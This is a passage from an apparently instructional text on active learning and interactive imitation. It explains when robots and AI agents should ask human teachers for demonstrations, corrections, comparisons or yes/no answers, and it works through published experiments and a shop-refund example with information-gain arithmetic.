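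The person chooses how often the robot may ask, such as in 1% of time steps. The robot then sets each of the two thresholds so that 1% of the situations it has visited exceed it. Because exceeding either threshold can trigger a request, the robot may ask almost twice as often as the person intended. In one experiment with a 1% target, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%.

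The robot takes control back only when its own action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median risk it has seen. This test is much stricter than the one for asking, so that the person gets a few long interruptions instead of many short ones.

### Letting the teacher decide

Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) lets the teacher decide when to take over. In the version that Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tested in *HG-DAgger*, the learner drives until the person judges that the car is no longer safe. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control to the learner. The learner trains only on what the person did while in control.

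Kelly and colleagues argue that people give better examples when they have full control for a while. In their driving simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger and with fewer collisions. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner chose more of the actions, possibly because the drivers felt the car lagging behind their commands and started to overcorrect. But HG-DAgger needs a person who watches constantly and reacts quickly.

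Hoque and colleagues compared the approaches on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg:

| Method | Success without help afterwards | Interruptions per training episode | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger learned the most, and it needed both its novelty test and its risk test: with either one removed, it succeeded only 49 times. But ThriftyDAgger also took more than twice as many human actions. By the burden formula, it burdens the person less than SafeDAgger does if each switch counts as more than about eight time steps, and less than HG-DAgger does only if each switch counts as more than about 38. But the formula leaves out the effort of watching, which is the main burden of HG-DAgger.

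That effort matters more when one person looks after several robots. In one experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger, the robots asked for help, and people played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, people had to keep watching the robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with HG-DAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. People found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and about 18 with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them nearly three times as often.

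### Newer triggers

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows that, in simulated driving, the moments when a policy is uncertain don't match the moments when a person would step in, and a fixed uncertainty threshold doesn't adapt as the policy improves. The paper's method instead learns a score for deciding when to request help.

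Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, avoid measuring the policy's uncertainty altogether. A separate model watches the camera images, reads the instruction and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help in either of two cases:

- **Progress drops.** Over the last 75 estimates, progress has fallen almost steadily (a rank correlation with time below −0.9) and is at least 0.05 below its peak. This happens when the robot drops an object.
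- **Progress stalls.** Over the last 225 estimates, progress shows no upward trend (a correlation below 0). This happens when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

Li and colleagues chose these numbers on four simulated tasks and then used them unchanged on a real robot. The table gives its success rate without help, before training and after two rounds of it:

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
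|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 49% | 64% | 53% | 55% |

With Diff-DAgger, another recent method, the robot asks when its policy is uncertain about its proposed action. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a single attempt changes it by five percentage points, and only the larger gaps mean much. The older methods often interrupted attempts that were going well, while Reward-DAgger rarely did.

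The drawback of the stall test is that the robot asks for help only after something has gone wrong. It may miss the same grasp for several seconds before the test detects a stall. That delay is fine when stacking blocks but not when carrying a full glass, because progress may not drop until the glass hits the floor. Li and colleagues suggest adding a model that predicts failures.

Helping the robot can also take much less effort, although the person still has to notice that something is wrong. In HG-DAgger and similar methods, the person usually has to steer the robot by remote control. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person draw a path on the camera image, mark a target point or give a rough direction. A small model turns this into a draft movement, and the robot's own policy refines it. After two or three rounds of retraining on these guided attempts, success at inserting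 bread rose by 21.3% on average across three robot policies, and the average number of interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47. For one of these policies, tested on three tasks, success rose by 15.5% and interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60.

### Help in advance or help on request

In all these methods, the agent asks in the middle of a movement. A language-model agent that writes a program for a robot has more time to decide. It can test a draft, see where it fails and then ask for help with that part. *ACE-CaP-0* (ACE-CaP Team, 2026) examined whether this works better than giving the agent all the help at the start.

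The agent had to write a program that makes a robot arm insert a charger into a socket. It could revise the program after trying it on the robot, but a person would reset the scene for these trials at most ten times. The team then froze the program and ran it 30 times. They did this under six conditions:

| Help available to the agent | Successes | Development hours | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
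| Text, on request | 18/30 (60%) | 5.9 | 0.86 |
| Text and videos of human hands, on request | 22/30 (73.3%) | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Text and robot demonstrations, on request | 26/30 (86.7%) | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| Text and robot demonstrations, all upfront | 16/30 (53.3%) | 7.2 | 1.16 |
| Robot demonstrations upfront, then development in simulation only | 0/30 (0%) | 3.5 | 1.86 |
| Text and robot demonstrations on request, simulation when the agent wants it | 30/30 (100%) | 2.6 | 1.09 |

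In a robot demonstration, a person moves the robot's arms through the task, and the agent receives the video, the path of the arms and the joint positions at key moments. If the agent receives a video of human hands instead, it still has to work out how the robot's arms should move.

The agent did much better when it could choose when to get help than when it got the same kinds of help at the start, and it finished in about half the time. The team thinks this is because the agent can ask about the difficulty it is facing. It might ask to see a grasp before its first attempt, or a different approach after the plug has missed the socket. An agent that gets everything at the start has to guess which parts of the demonstrations will matter.

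This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because each condition had only one development run. The 30 trials measure how reliable one finished program is and don't replicate the comparison between conditions. If the agent had started again with upfront help, it might have found a better grasp and reached 27 out of 30. The run with robot demonstrations on request is also the reference for the comparisons of form, timing and simulation. If that run was lucky, it made upfront help, text and human video look worse than they are. The development hours don't measure how much of a person's time each condition took, so we can't tell whether help on request saved the teacher any work.

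The two simulation results are easier to explain. The program the agent developed only in simulation failed to grasp the plug because the simulated camera measured depth at close range, where the real one has blind spots. When the agent could go back and forth between simulation and robot, the real trials exposed such errors. Simulation is useful here because an agent that can find something out for itself doesn't have to interrupt anyone.

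The team then used the most successful combination on eight tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent. The finished programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92.1%. Out of 30 trials per task, they succeeded in 30 for inserting the charger, 29 for plating chicken pieces, 28 each for nesting cups and turning a parcel, 27 each for uncapping a bottle, putting flowers in a vase and packing shoes, and 25 for packing bread. These results show that an agent that chooses when to ask can produce reliable programs. But the team didn't try upfront help on the other seven tasks, so we can't tell from the total how much the timing contributed.

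### How people react to the timing of questions

A teacher may ignore a well-timed question or resent it. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach the robot Simon to recognise figures made of two paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of a square. People laid out two shapes and told Simon whether they made a house. Simon could then ask them to swap one shape for another. Each person taught four figures, one under each of these arrangements:

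- **No questions.** Simon only listened.
- **Constant questions.** Simon asked after every example.
- **Conditional questions.** Simon asked only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of all possible examples would teach it nothing.
- **Invited questions.** Simon asked only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?"

When Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught their figure exactly. All three kinds of questioning led to better results, and how well Simon learned did not differ significantly between them. People also enjoyed the sessions more and thought Simon was more intelligent when it asked questions.

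The people teaching disagreed about when questions should come. Constant questions made teaching easiest, and one person liked not having to think, but others felt bombarded or pushed to the side. Some found the conditional questions confusing because they seemed to come at random. When people had to choose between conditional and invited questions, two-thirds chose invited questions. But each arrangement always went with the same figure, so some people may have been choosing the figure they preferred.

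The experimenters had told people that they didn't have to do what Simon asked. People answered a larger share of the constant questions than of the conditional or invited ones, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to ignore constant questions most often. One reason is that many of the conditional and invited questions were useless. Simon could ask for only one shape to change at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to get a useful example, and the first could produce an example it already understood. People noticed this, and most of the conditional questions they ignored were of this kind. Another possible reason is that a late question interrupts the plan of a teacher who has been in charge from the start.

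So asking less often doesn't by itself make people more willing to answer. Cakmak and colleagues recommend that a robot avoid asking questions whose answers it already knows and establish early who leads the session. The shop's assistant could agree with the owner on the first day to send its questions at five o'clock, and then keep to that time.

### When to stop asking

By the rule at the start of this section, an agent should stop asking questions when none of those left is worth the trouble of asking, even if it is still uncertain. Suppose the assistant knows that the owner refuses large refunds but not whether the limit is €100 or €150. If nothing in the shop costs more than €60, it has no reason to find out.

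Chernova and Veloso use a practical version of this rule, in which learning is complete once the learner no longer asks for demonstrations and the teacher no longer has to correct it. Both conditions are necessary because an agent can stop asking when it is confident but wrong. The car with a single confidence threshold stopped asking after 1,008 demonstrations and still spent 3.8% of its time in collision.

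A fixed budget for questions can keep a robot asking for help even after it has become very good at its task. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds by comparing situations with one another, so the robot will still tend to ask about the 1% of situations it finds hardest. Hoque and colleagues suggest changing the budget over time, with fewer requests after training than during it, and fewer at night, when people are less available.

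Teachers are not good at judging when to stop either. In the experiment with Simon, people who got no questions overestimated how much the robot had learned, which can lead a teacher to stop too early. People who got questions underestimated how much it had learned and went on teaching after it had finished, so the questions saved no time overall. A robot that is still asking questions seems not to have understood, and Simon had no way to say that it was done.

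Simon could have worked out when further examples would teach it nothing, because it kept a list of all the definitions of "house" that fitted its examples and could check whether only one was left. In an earlier pilot study, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, had Simon shrug whenever the definitions on its list gave different answers for an example, so a nod without a shrug meant that they all gave the same answer. An agent with several definitions left can at least tell the teacher what it now believes and which cases it would still ask about.

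Chernova and Veloso also advise keeping the two tests on after training, since they take almost no computation. If the shop starts selling furniture, the first request for a €900 refund will be far from every example the assistant has seen, and it should ask again.

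## Choosing between a demonstration, a correction, a comparison and a question

An agent that has decided to ask must still choose what to ask for. To weigh what it would learn from each kind of answer against the teacher's effort, it needs to quantify that learning.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

The usual number is *information gain*, the expected drop in the agent's uncertainty once it has the answer. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. If the agent gives each possible rule i a probability pᵢ, then

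entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

information gain = entropy now − expected entropy after the answer

Four equally likely refund rules have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a single remaining rule has 0.

Suppose the assistant drafts a full refund for the customer who wants €400 back after eight days and asks, "Would you send this?" The answer would be yes under two of the four rules and no under the other two. Either answer leaves two rules, so it provides 1 bit of information. No yes/no question can provide more than that on average, and many provide less. If the customer wants €400 back after 90 days, the answer would be yes only under "refund everyone". A no, which has a 75% chance, leaves three rules, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so this question provides 0.81 bits on average.

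Now suppose the assistant asks the owner to write the reply to that same customer, and the owner always gives a reason for refusing. Each of the four rules leads to a different reply: a refund, a refusal because of the date, a refusal because of the sum, or a refusal because of both. The reply therefore identifies the rule and gains the full 2 bits. If the owner refuses without giving a reason, the gain falls back to 0.81 bits, less than the best yes/no question would provide.

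These figures assume that the owner never makes a mistake. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, show what changes when teachers do, by writing the same quantity in another way:

information gain = agent's uncertainty about the answer − teacher's own uncertainty about the answer

Teachers are very unsure which option to choose when the options look about equally good. For example, a self-driving car may have learned only that its passenger wants to merge at between 20 and 30 mph. Asking "24.9 or 25.1?" would split the range in half, but the passenger can't tell the two speeds apart, so the answer would be random and the car would learn almost nothing.

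An older method, volume removal, scores a question only by how hard it is for the agent to predict the answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing the teacher the same option twice gets the highest possible score. They compared volume removal with information gain, using 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. In all three tasks, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

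### Every answer as a choice

To calculate the gain, the agent must know how likely each answer is under each reward function it still considers possible. It can work this out for any kind of request by treating the teacher's answer as a choice from a set of options, which Jeon and colleagues call *reward-rational choice*. The agent has to specify the options and a *grounding*, which translates each option into a behaviour that the reward function can score. For example, if a person can switch a robot off, "off" stands for staying put from that moment on, and leaving the switch alone stands for the path the robot had planned. The formula for the noisily rational teacher then turns the scores of these behaviours into probabilities.

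Metz and colleagues describe six kinds of feedback in this form, including ratings on a scale. The agent can also use different kinds of answers to update the same beliefs by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β.

For each request it could make, the agent lists the possible answers, works out what it would believe after each one, and averages the drop in entropy. It then makes the request with the largest average drop relative to the time and effort it takes. This selection rule is greedy, meaning the agent considers only the next answer and not the questions that might follow.

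Jeon and colleagues tested this on small coloured grids, where a simulated robot had to learn how much a person liked or disliked crossing each colour. Demonstrations were the best request early on, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The simulated teacher made no mistakes. The robot chose its requests with a simpler rule that counted how many reward functions would remain. This rule scored comparisons by their worst answer but demonstrations by their average one, which may have favoured demonstrations.

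### Counting the teacher's time

How long do the different answers take? Cakmak and Thomaz measured this in an experiment in which 18 people taught the robot Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. People gave two demonstrations of each skill, and Simon then asked two scripted questions about it. The questions about cereal were label questions, those about salt asked for demonstrations and those about soda were feature questions. Afterwards, people named the best and worst kind of question in three respects:

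| | Label question | Demonstration | Feature question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartest / least smart | 3 / 6 | 2 / 11 | 13 / 1 |
| Most / least informative | 4 / 6 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Easiest / hardest to answer | 10 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 5 / 7 |
| Time for Simon to ask | 14.11 s | 7.36 s | 9.56 s |
| Time for the person to answer | 3.31 s | 24.07 s | 7.17 s |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant. People disagreed about which questions were informative, partly because they understood "informative" differently. The average time for feature questions drops to 4.07 seconds without the few people who didn't understand them at first. Each kind of question was always paired with the same skill, so the skill itself may account for some of the differences.

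The quick answers sometimes left out conditions. One person said yes to a way of pouring cereal but noted in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. However, Simon's second label question showed a valid way of pouring that none of the 18 people had demonstrated, probably because it was hard to push the arm into that position.

If we use these times for the shop, the yes/no question yields 1 bit in 3.31 seconds, or 0.30 bits per second, and the demonstration yields 2 bits in 24.07 seconds, or 0.08 bits per second. The yes/no question therefore yields information more than three times as fast.

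This changes if each request also interrupts the owner. With an interruption that costs F seconds, the demonstration is more efficient when

2 / (24.07 + F) > 1 / (3.31 + F)

which is true when F is more than about 17.5 seconds. If the owner loses five minutes to every interruption, the demonstration gains almost twice as much per minute.

But the assistant can ask two yes/no questions in one interruption. It could show the owner a draft refund for the customer who wants €400 after eight days and another for the customer who wants €20 after 90 days. The two answers identify the rule in 6.62 seconds, so asking both questions together is faster than asking for a demonstration, however long the interruption is. A long interruption is a reason to ask for a demonstration only if the agent can't group its questions.

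The teacher also had to watch Simon perform the whole movement before judging it. With that time included, a label question takes 17.4 seconds for 1 bit, while a demonstration takes 31.4 seconds for 2 bits, or 15.7 seconds per bit. The demonstration then takes less time per bit, even without counting the burden of interrupting the teacher. Viewing time matters less for agents that write text, because a shop owner can read a short draft much faster than Simon can pour cereal.

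These calculations also assume that the right rule is among the four. If the owner offers store credit for large sums, a written reply would reveal this, but two yes/no answers would not. Information gain doesn't count the value of a demonstration that shows the agent something it hadn't thought of, so an agent that is unsure of its list of rules should favour open requests more than the calculation suggests.

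### What INQUIRE asks for

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, built a robot learner that compares four kinds of request by information gain before every question. It treats them as follows:

| Request | What the robot offers | What the teacher can choose | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A starting point | Any behaviour | The chosen behaviour beats all the others |
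| Correction | One behaviour | Any behaviour | The new version beats the one offered |
| Comparison | Two behaviours | Either of them | The chosen one beats the other |
| Yes/no question | One behaviour | Yes or no | Yes: it beats all the others. No: the others beat it |

A teacher has as many options when correcting as when demonstrating, but INQUIRE infers less from a correction. This is sensible, because a shop owner who edits a draft may stop as soon as it is tolerable. The edited version is then better than the draft but may not be what the owner would have written from scratch. INQUIRE's reading of a yes is less convincing, because people also say yes to drafts that are only good enough.

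INQUIRE uses a random sample of possible behaviours because there are too many to list. It also keeps a sample of possible reward functions and calculates how likely each answer would be under each one. It computes the underlying scores once and reuses them for all four kinds of request, which makes the comparison practical.

To account for effort, INQUIRE divides the information gain by the logarithm of an effort value. Fitzgerald and colleagues set this value at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes/no question. They chose these numbers as examples rather than measuring them.

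Because INQUIRE divides by the logarithm of the effort, a demonstration needs to provide only 1.86 times as much information as a yes/no question to score higher, even though it takes four times as much effort. In the refund case, the demonstration scores 2/ln 20 = 0.67 and the yes/no question scores 1/ln 5 = 0.62, so INQUIRE would ask for the demonstration. Dividing by the effort itself would give scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and INQUIRE would ask the yes/no question instead.

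The result also depends on the unit of cost. If we divide both costs by four, to 5 and 1.25, the scores become 1.24 and 4.48, and INQUIRE would switch to the yes/no question even though a demonstration still costs four times as much. Anyone who uses this formula therefore has to choose the scale of the costs as carefully as their ratios.

The tests covered four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza, with 20 requests each. Without cost weighting, INQUIRE first asked for one demonstration in three of the problems and then switched to comparisons, although it occasionally went back to demonstrations in the landing problem. In the remaining problem, where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. With cost weighting, it asked more yes/no questions, sometimes at the start and sometimes later.

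On average across all the problems, a robot using INQUIRE learned better than robots that used only one kind of request or a robot that always took three demonstrations before its comparisons. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting point. A second demonstration from there is likely to be almost identical to the first, and INQUIRE could predict that the robot would learn little from it.

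The simulated teacher always gave the best possible answer, and INQUIRE assumed the same high reliability (β = 20) for every kind of request. As Fitzgerald and colleagues point out, the consequences of a real mistake depend on the kind of request. A clumsy demonstration may still be roughly right, but a mistaken yes or no gives the robot the opposite of the truth. INQUIRE also couldn't choose which situation to ask about. In the shop, the agent would have to ask about whichever customer wrote last, even if that customer wanted €22.

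### Whether demonstrations should come first

The simulations by Jeon and by Fitzgerald both favour an early demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues consider a robot that is given some demonstrations it didn't choose but chooses which comparisons to ask for. They prove that the robot learns at least as much by taking in the demonstrations before choosing its comparisons as by taking them in afterwards.

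The argument is short. The total information in a set of demonstrations and answers is the same in whatever order they arrive:

total = information from the demonstrations + information the answers add to them

The demonstrations therefore provide the same information in both cases, and only the choice of questions differs. A robot that has already seen the demonstrations can pick the questions that add most to them, while one that asks first may waste a question on something the demonstrations would show anyway.

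This is certain for a single question. When the robot asks several questions, it picks each one greedily, and the resulting series can gather less information than another series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in a separate passage that greedy selection by information gain has no theoretical guarantee, which weakens the proof for longer series.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that the robot doesn't choose the demonstrations. It supports reading the owner's two pasted replies before asking anything, which is good but uncontroversial advice. It doesn't show that the assistant should ask for a third reply before it asks a yes/no question, and the opposite order may well be better. The assistant could first ask, "Do you ever refuse a refund?" If the owner says no, "refund everyone" is the only rule left, and the owner doesn't have to write another reply. Bıyık and colleagues say that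 when a robot can choose between several kinds of request, the best order may depend on how demanding and how informative each one is.

In the simulations, putting demonstrations first was consistently better, but only slightly. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. One demonstration and 10 comparisons taught a simulated robot as much as 30 comparisons alone did in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. In the arm task, three demonstrations were worse than one, because good demonstrations were harder to give and the extra ones increased the robot's confidence in a wrong reward function.

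A study with 15 people and a real robot arm compared two ways of training the robot, one with five demonstrations and the other with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People thought the robot that had asked for comparisons did the task better, and they preferred to train robots that way. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. But people didn't find the comparisons significantly easier, and several complained that the robot took about 45 seconds to prepare each one, or about 11 minutes for all 15.

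There is also a case for starting with a feature question, a type INQUIRE doesn't include. In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* (Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, 2018), a learner had to recognise the main dish, snack, fruit and drink in a lunch from robot camera images and simulated sensor readings. Each object came with 90 measurements, many of them irrelevant. The learner could ask for an example of a fruit, ask what a particular object was, or ask, only once, which measurements mattered.

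On the easier of two tasks, strategies that began with the feature question levelled off after about 20 questions, while strategies with only one kind of question needed about 40. The accuracy of another learner, which picked its questions at random, jumped whenever it happened to ask about the features, which makes sense because one answer removed dozens of measurements that would otherwise have confused it. But the teacher was one of the paper's authors and knew what the measurements meant. Few people could pick useful measurements from a robot's sensors, though a shop owner can easily say which details of a refund request matter.

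Bullard and colleagues also built a learner that simulates the possible answers to each question and asks only if it expects to improve. It requested demonstrations in 32% to 52% of its questions, compared with 13% to 20% for the fixed strategy that used all three kinds of question. Its calculation left out the teacher's effort, so it did not penalize demonstrations for the work they require.

### How reliable the teacher is

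Assuming a perfect teacher overstates the value of demonstrations. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) varied the teacher's rationality, β, in simulation. They found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at high β but less informative at low β, even when the teacher had the same β for both.

The refund example shows how this can happen. Assume that the right answer scores one point more than each wrong one. In a yes/no question, the owner has one way to go wrong. In a written reply to the customer who wants €400 after 90 days, the owner has three. The noisily rational formula then gives these information gains:

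| β | Yes/no question | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.044 bits | 0.039 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 3 | 0.72 bits | 1.24 bits |
| 5 | 0.94 bits | 1.83 bits |

With a very unreliable owner, the extra ways to go wrong outweigh the extra detail. The yes/no question here amounts to a comparison between a refund and a refusal, so this is the same effect on a small scale. Comparisons also let the agent pick two very different options, so even a distracted person will usually choose correctly.

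In practice, β probably also differs between kinds of request. Steering a robot arm with a keyboard, for example, is harder than picking the better of two videos. If the owner writes the right reply 70% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong replies, the agent gains 0.64 bits from a demonstration. If the owner answers yes/no questions correctly 95% of the time, the agent gains 0.71 bits from one, so the yes/no question is more informative and also takes less effort.

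An agent that assumes too high a β asks for demonstrations when it should offer comparisons, and it reads too much into the answers it gets. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability the agent assigns to a teacher's mistaken answer under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. Assuming too low a β does less harm. If the teacher is perfect, the true reward function still explains the answers as well as any other does, and the agent is only less confident than it could be. An agent that is unsure of β should therefore choose a low estimate.

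A better solution is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues give the teacher a known goal, ask for demonstrations or comparisons that serve it, and find the β that best explains the results. Their robots used four goals with five answers each. When the simulated teacher was unreliable, these robots learned much better than robots that assumed β = 1. The shop's assistant could tell the owner, "Imagine your limit is 14 days," and see how consistently the owner applies it. Twenty practice answers would be a lot to ask of a shop owner, but Ghosal and colleagues note that an agent could also estimate β from ordinary answers without knowing the goal.

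INQUIRE's preference for an early demonstration is what we would expect with a perfect teacher and a high assumed β. We can't infer from it what INQUIRE would do with a tired teacher.

### Requests that may go unanswered

A teacher may also ignore a request that takes too much work. Suppose the owner answers 90% of yes/no questions but writes only 40% of the replies the assistant requests as demonstrations. If the assistant learns nothing from an unanswered request, it gains an average of 0.9 bits from asking a yes/no question and 0.8 bits from requesting a demonstration.

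Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, include this in the choice. Their robots know how to do a task but not what damage to avoid on the way, such as breaking a vase or driving over grass. A robot can ask a person to approve actions, correct them, rank two of them or demonstrate a safe one, and it can ask how serious any damage would be. For each of these formats, it knows the cost and the probability of getting an answer. It then picks the format with the highest value of

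chance of an answer / (V × cost) + bonus for formats it has rarely received

The bonus makes the robot try formats it has little experience with. V is the average difference between what the person's answers have shown and what the robot's model predicts after training on them. The formula divides by V, so a format scores well when this difference is small, meaning the robot has learned what the answers showed. Anand and Saisubramanian confusingly call V the format's information gain, even though a smaller V gives a higher score. Unlike the information gain that INQUIRE uses, V looks back at earlier answers instead of predicting the next one.

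In four simulated settings, the method caused about as much damage as the best alternatives, or less. Those alternatives included always choosing the format that takes the least effort, always choosing the one most likely to get an answer, and choosing by the teacher's reliability, as Ghosal does. Caution made the robot less efficient at its task. In a simulated city, its average score for reaching the goal, where lower is better, was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the grass and 51 for a robot that knew all the penalties from the start.

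The same experiments are evidence against asking for feedback in any fixed order. Asking for demonstrated actions before corrections worked better when a robot had to push a box past hazards, but the reverse order worked better when it had to get past vases and couldn't avoid all of them. Corrections alone also did well in several settings, but the person had to watch the robot all the time.

The simulated people always answered correctly when they answered, and the robot was given in advance how likely they were to answer. A new assistant doesn't have this information about its owner. It could start with a guess and adjust it as the owner answers some requests and ignores others.

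### Who should do the work

Once a robot using ASQ has identified which feature the teacher neglected, it names the feature and asks for a few more demonstrations. In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues object that this puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to demonstrate that feature. They want the robot to prepare pairs of paths that differ on the neglected feature and let the person choose between them.

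A person who has just heard about the laptop may give a good demonstration the second time, and a demonstration can show exactly how much distance to keep. A comparison provides at most 1 bit of information, so the robot needs several. But a comparison requires no skill with the robot, and the person doesn't have to manage the cup, the laptop and the arm at once.

Comparisons are only cheap if the robot asks about the right thing, and careless demonstrations get in the way of this. If the teacher ignored the laptop, the robot may have concluded with some confidence that the laptop doesn't matter. A standard learner starts from that belief and has to spend its first questions undoing it. Merker and colleagues replace it with an *informed prior*, which treats three groups of features differently:

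- **Well-taught features.** The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- **Neglected features.** The robot discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- **Irrelevant features.** The robot assumes that the weight is close to zero.

Most of the robot's uncertainty is now about the neglected features. It doesn't need a special rule to ask about them, because questions about them have the highest information gain.

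As in ASQ, the robot explains which feature it is unsure about, but here it does so with each comparison. It then interprets the answer as if the person had looked only at that feature, by setting β to zero for all the others.

### Testing the targeted comparisons

Merker and colleagues reused the simulated coffee scene from the ASQ study and added one in which the arm carried a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. The simulated teacher again neglected one or two of four relevant features in its 10 demonstrations, but then answered comparison questions. There were 20 combinations of scene and neglected features.

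Averaged over all 20, the informed prior did 13.0% better than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed. The averages are a better guide to what to expect. A version that only pushed irrelevant features towards zero also beat the standard method, but by less, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

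The explanations had a more mixed effect in simulation. With one neglected feature, they helped at first, but the robot's performance then declined as it asked more questions. The simulated person looked only at the laptop, so the answers didn't show how much the laptop matters compared with keeping the cup upright. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so as the laptop's weight grew, the others shrank. The robot learned that the laptop mattered but gave it too much weight relative to everything else.

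In the user study, 12 people each tried four versions: one with the informed prior, one with explanations, one with both and one with neither. In each version, they answered 10 comparisons for a robot that knew too little about the laptop and 10 for one that knew too little about the person. The informed prior and the explanations both significantly improved what the robot learned. Each helped about as much as the other when used alone, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

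People found the comparisons easier to understand and answer when they came with an explanation. Their workload, on a standard scale from 0 to 100, fell from about 25 to about 17. The informed prior didn't change the workload. But people didn't significantly prefer any of the four versions. Some liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to balance the features themselves or weren't sure how much priority to give the one the robot had named.

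This fits the decline in the simulations. In both cases, the remedy may be to widen the focus after the first few questions. The robot could start with "Please focus on the laptop" and later ask, "Taking everything into account, which path do you prefer?" Merker and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tested when to switch.

The study leaves out some of the difficulties of real use. The robot always had the correct list of neglected features, so it never acted on a wrong diagnosis. A simulated teacher gave the careless demonstrations. The experimenters gave the human participants four goals, such as keeping the mug upright, but people with half-formed preferences of their own might answer less consistently.

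Merker and colleagues also tried the method on a real arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a live cat on the counter, although the robot learned in simulation. When the demonstrations didn't account for the cat, the robot still carried the knife much closer to it after 10 comparisons with the standard method than with the informed prior. When the demonstrations didn't account only for where the knife pointed, the two methods produced similar paths, because the robot could choose from many paths that pointed the knife in different directions.

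Do comparisons actually save the teacher effort? Merker and colleagues checked this by comparing their 12 participants with 12 others who had given extra demonstrations by moving the robot's arm in the earlier ASQ study. Both groups had heard explanations:

| Workload (0–100) | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

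Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. Comparisons spare people the work of pushing a robot arm around, but there is no good evidence that they take less thought. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also didn't compare how much the robot learned from each kind of help, so it doesn't show whether a few good demonstrations would have been worth the extra physical effort.

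For an agent that handles text, the physical difference mostly disappears, leaving the difference in writing time. A shop owner may find it quicker to type "No, offer store credit" than to read and compare two long drafts.

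## Choosing which case to ask about

Unless the agent asks a feature question, it has to ask about a particular case, such as one customer or one starting position for a robot arm. INQUIRE had to use whatever case came up. An agent that can choose should pick a case where the readings it still considers possible give different results, and that the teacher can recognise and handle.

### What makes a case informative

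Asking about a third small, prompt request would teach the assistant nothing, because all four refund rules predict the same reply. If the assistant asks about a customer who wants €400 back after 90 days, the owner's explanation of the decision can reveal the rule. If the owner will only answer yes or no, a request that is either late or large, but not both, is better because either answer rules out two of the four rules.

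Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, give the general result. If N readings are equally likely and each answer a leaves Nₐ of them, the uncertainty the agent can expect to have afterwards is

(1/N) × Σ Nₐ log₂ Nₐ

A question with a given number of possible answers leaves the least uncertainty on average when the answers split the readings into equal groups, such as two and two instead of one and three. A question with more possible answers can leave even less. The agent could even list every reading and ask the teacher to pick one, but the teacher would then have to study the whole list. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with few answers and an even split.

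The even split is best only if the readings are equally likely. If the assistant gives "refund everyone" a 70% chance and the other three rules 10% each, the yes/no question about the late, expensive customer yields 0.88 bits and the one about the merely expensive customer yields 0.72.

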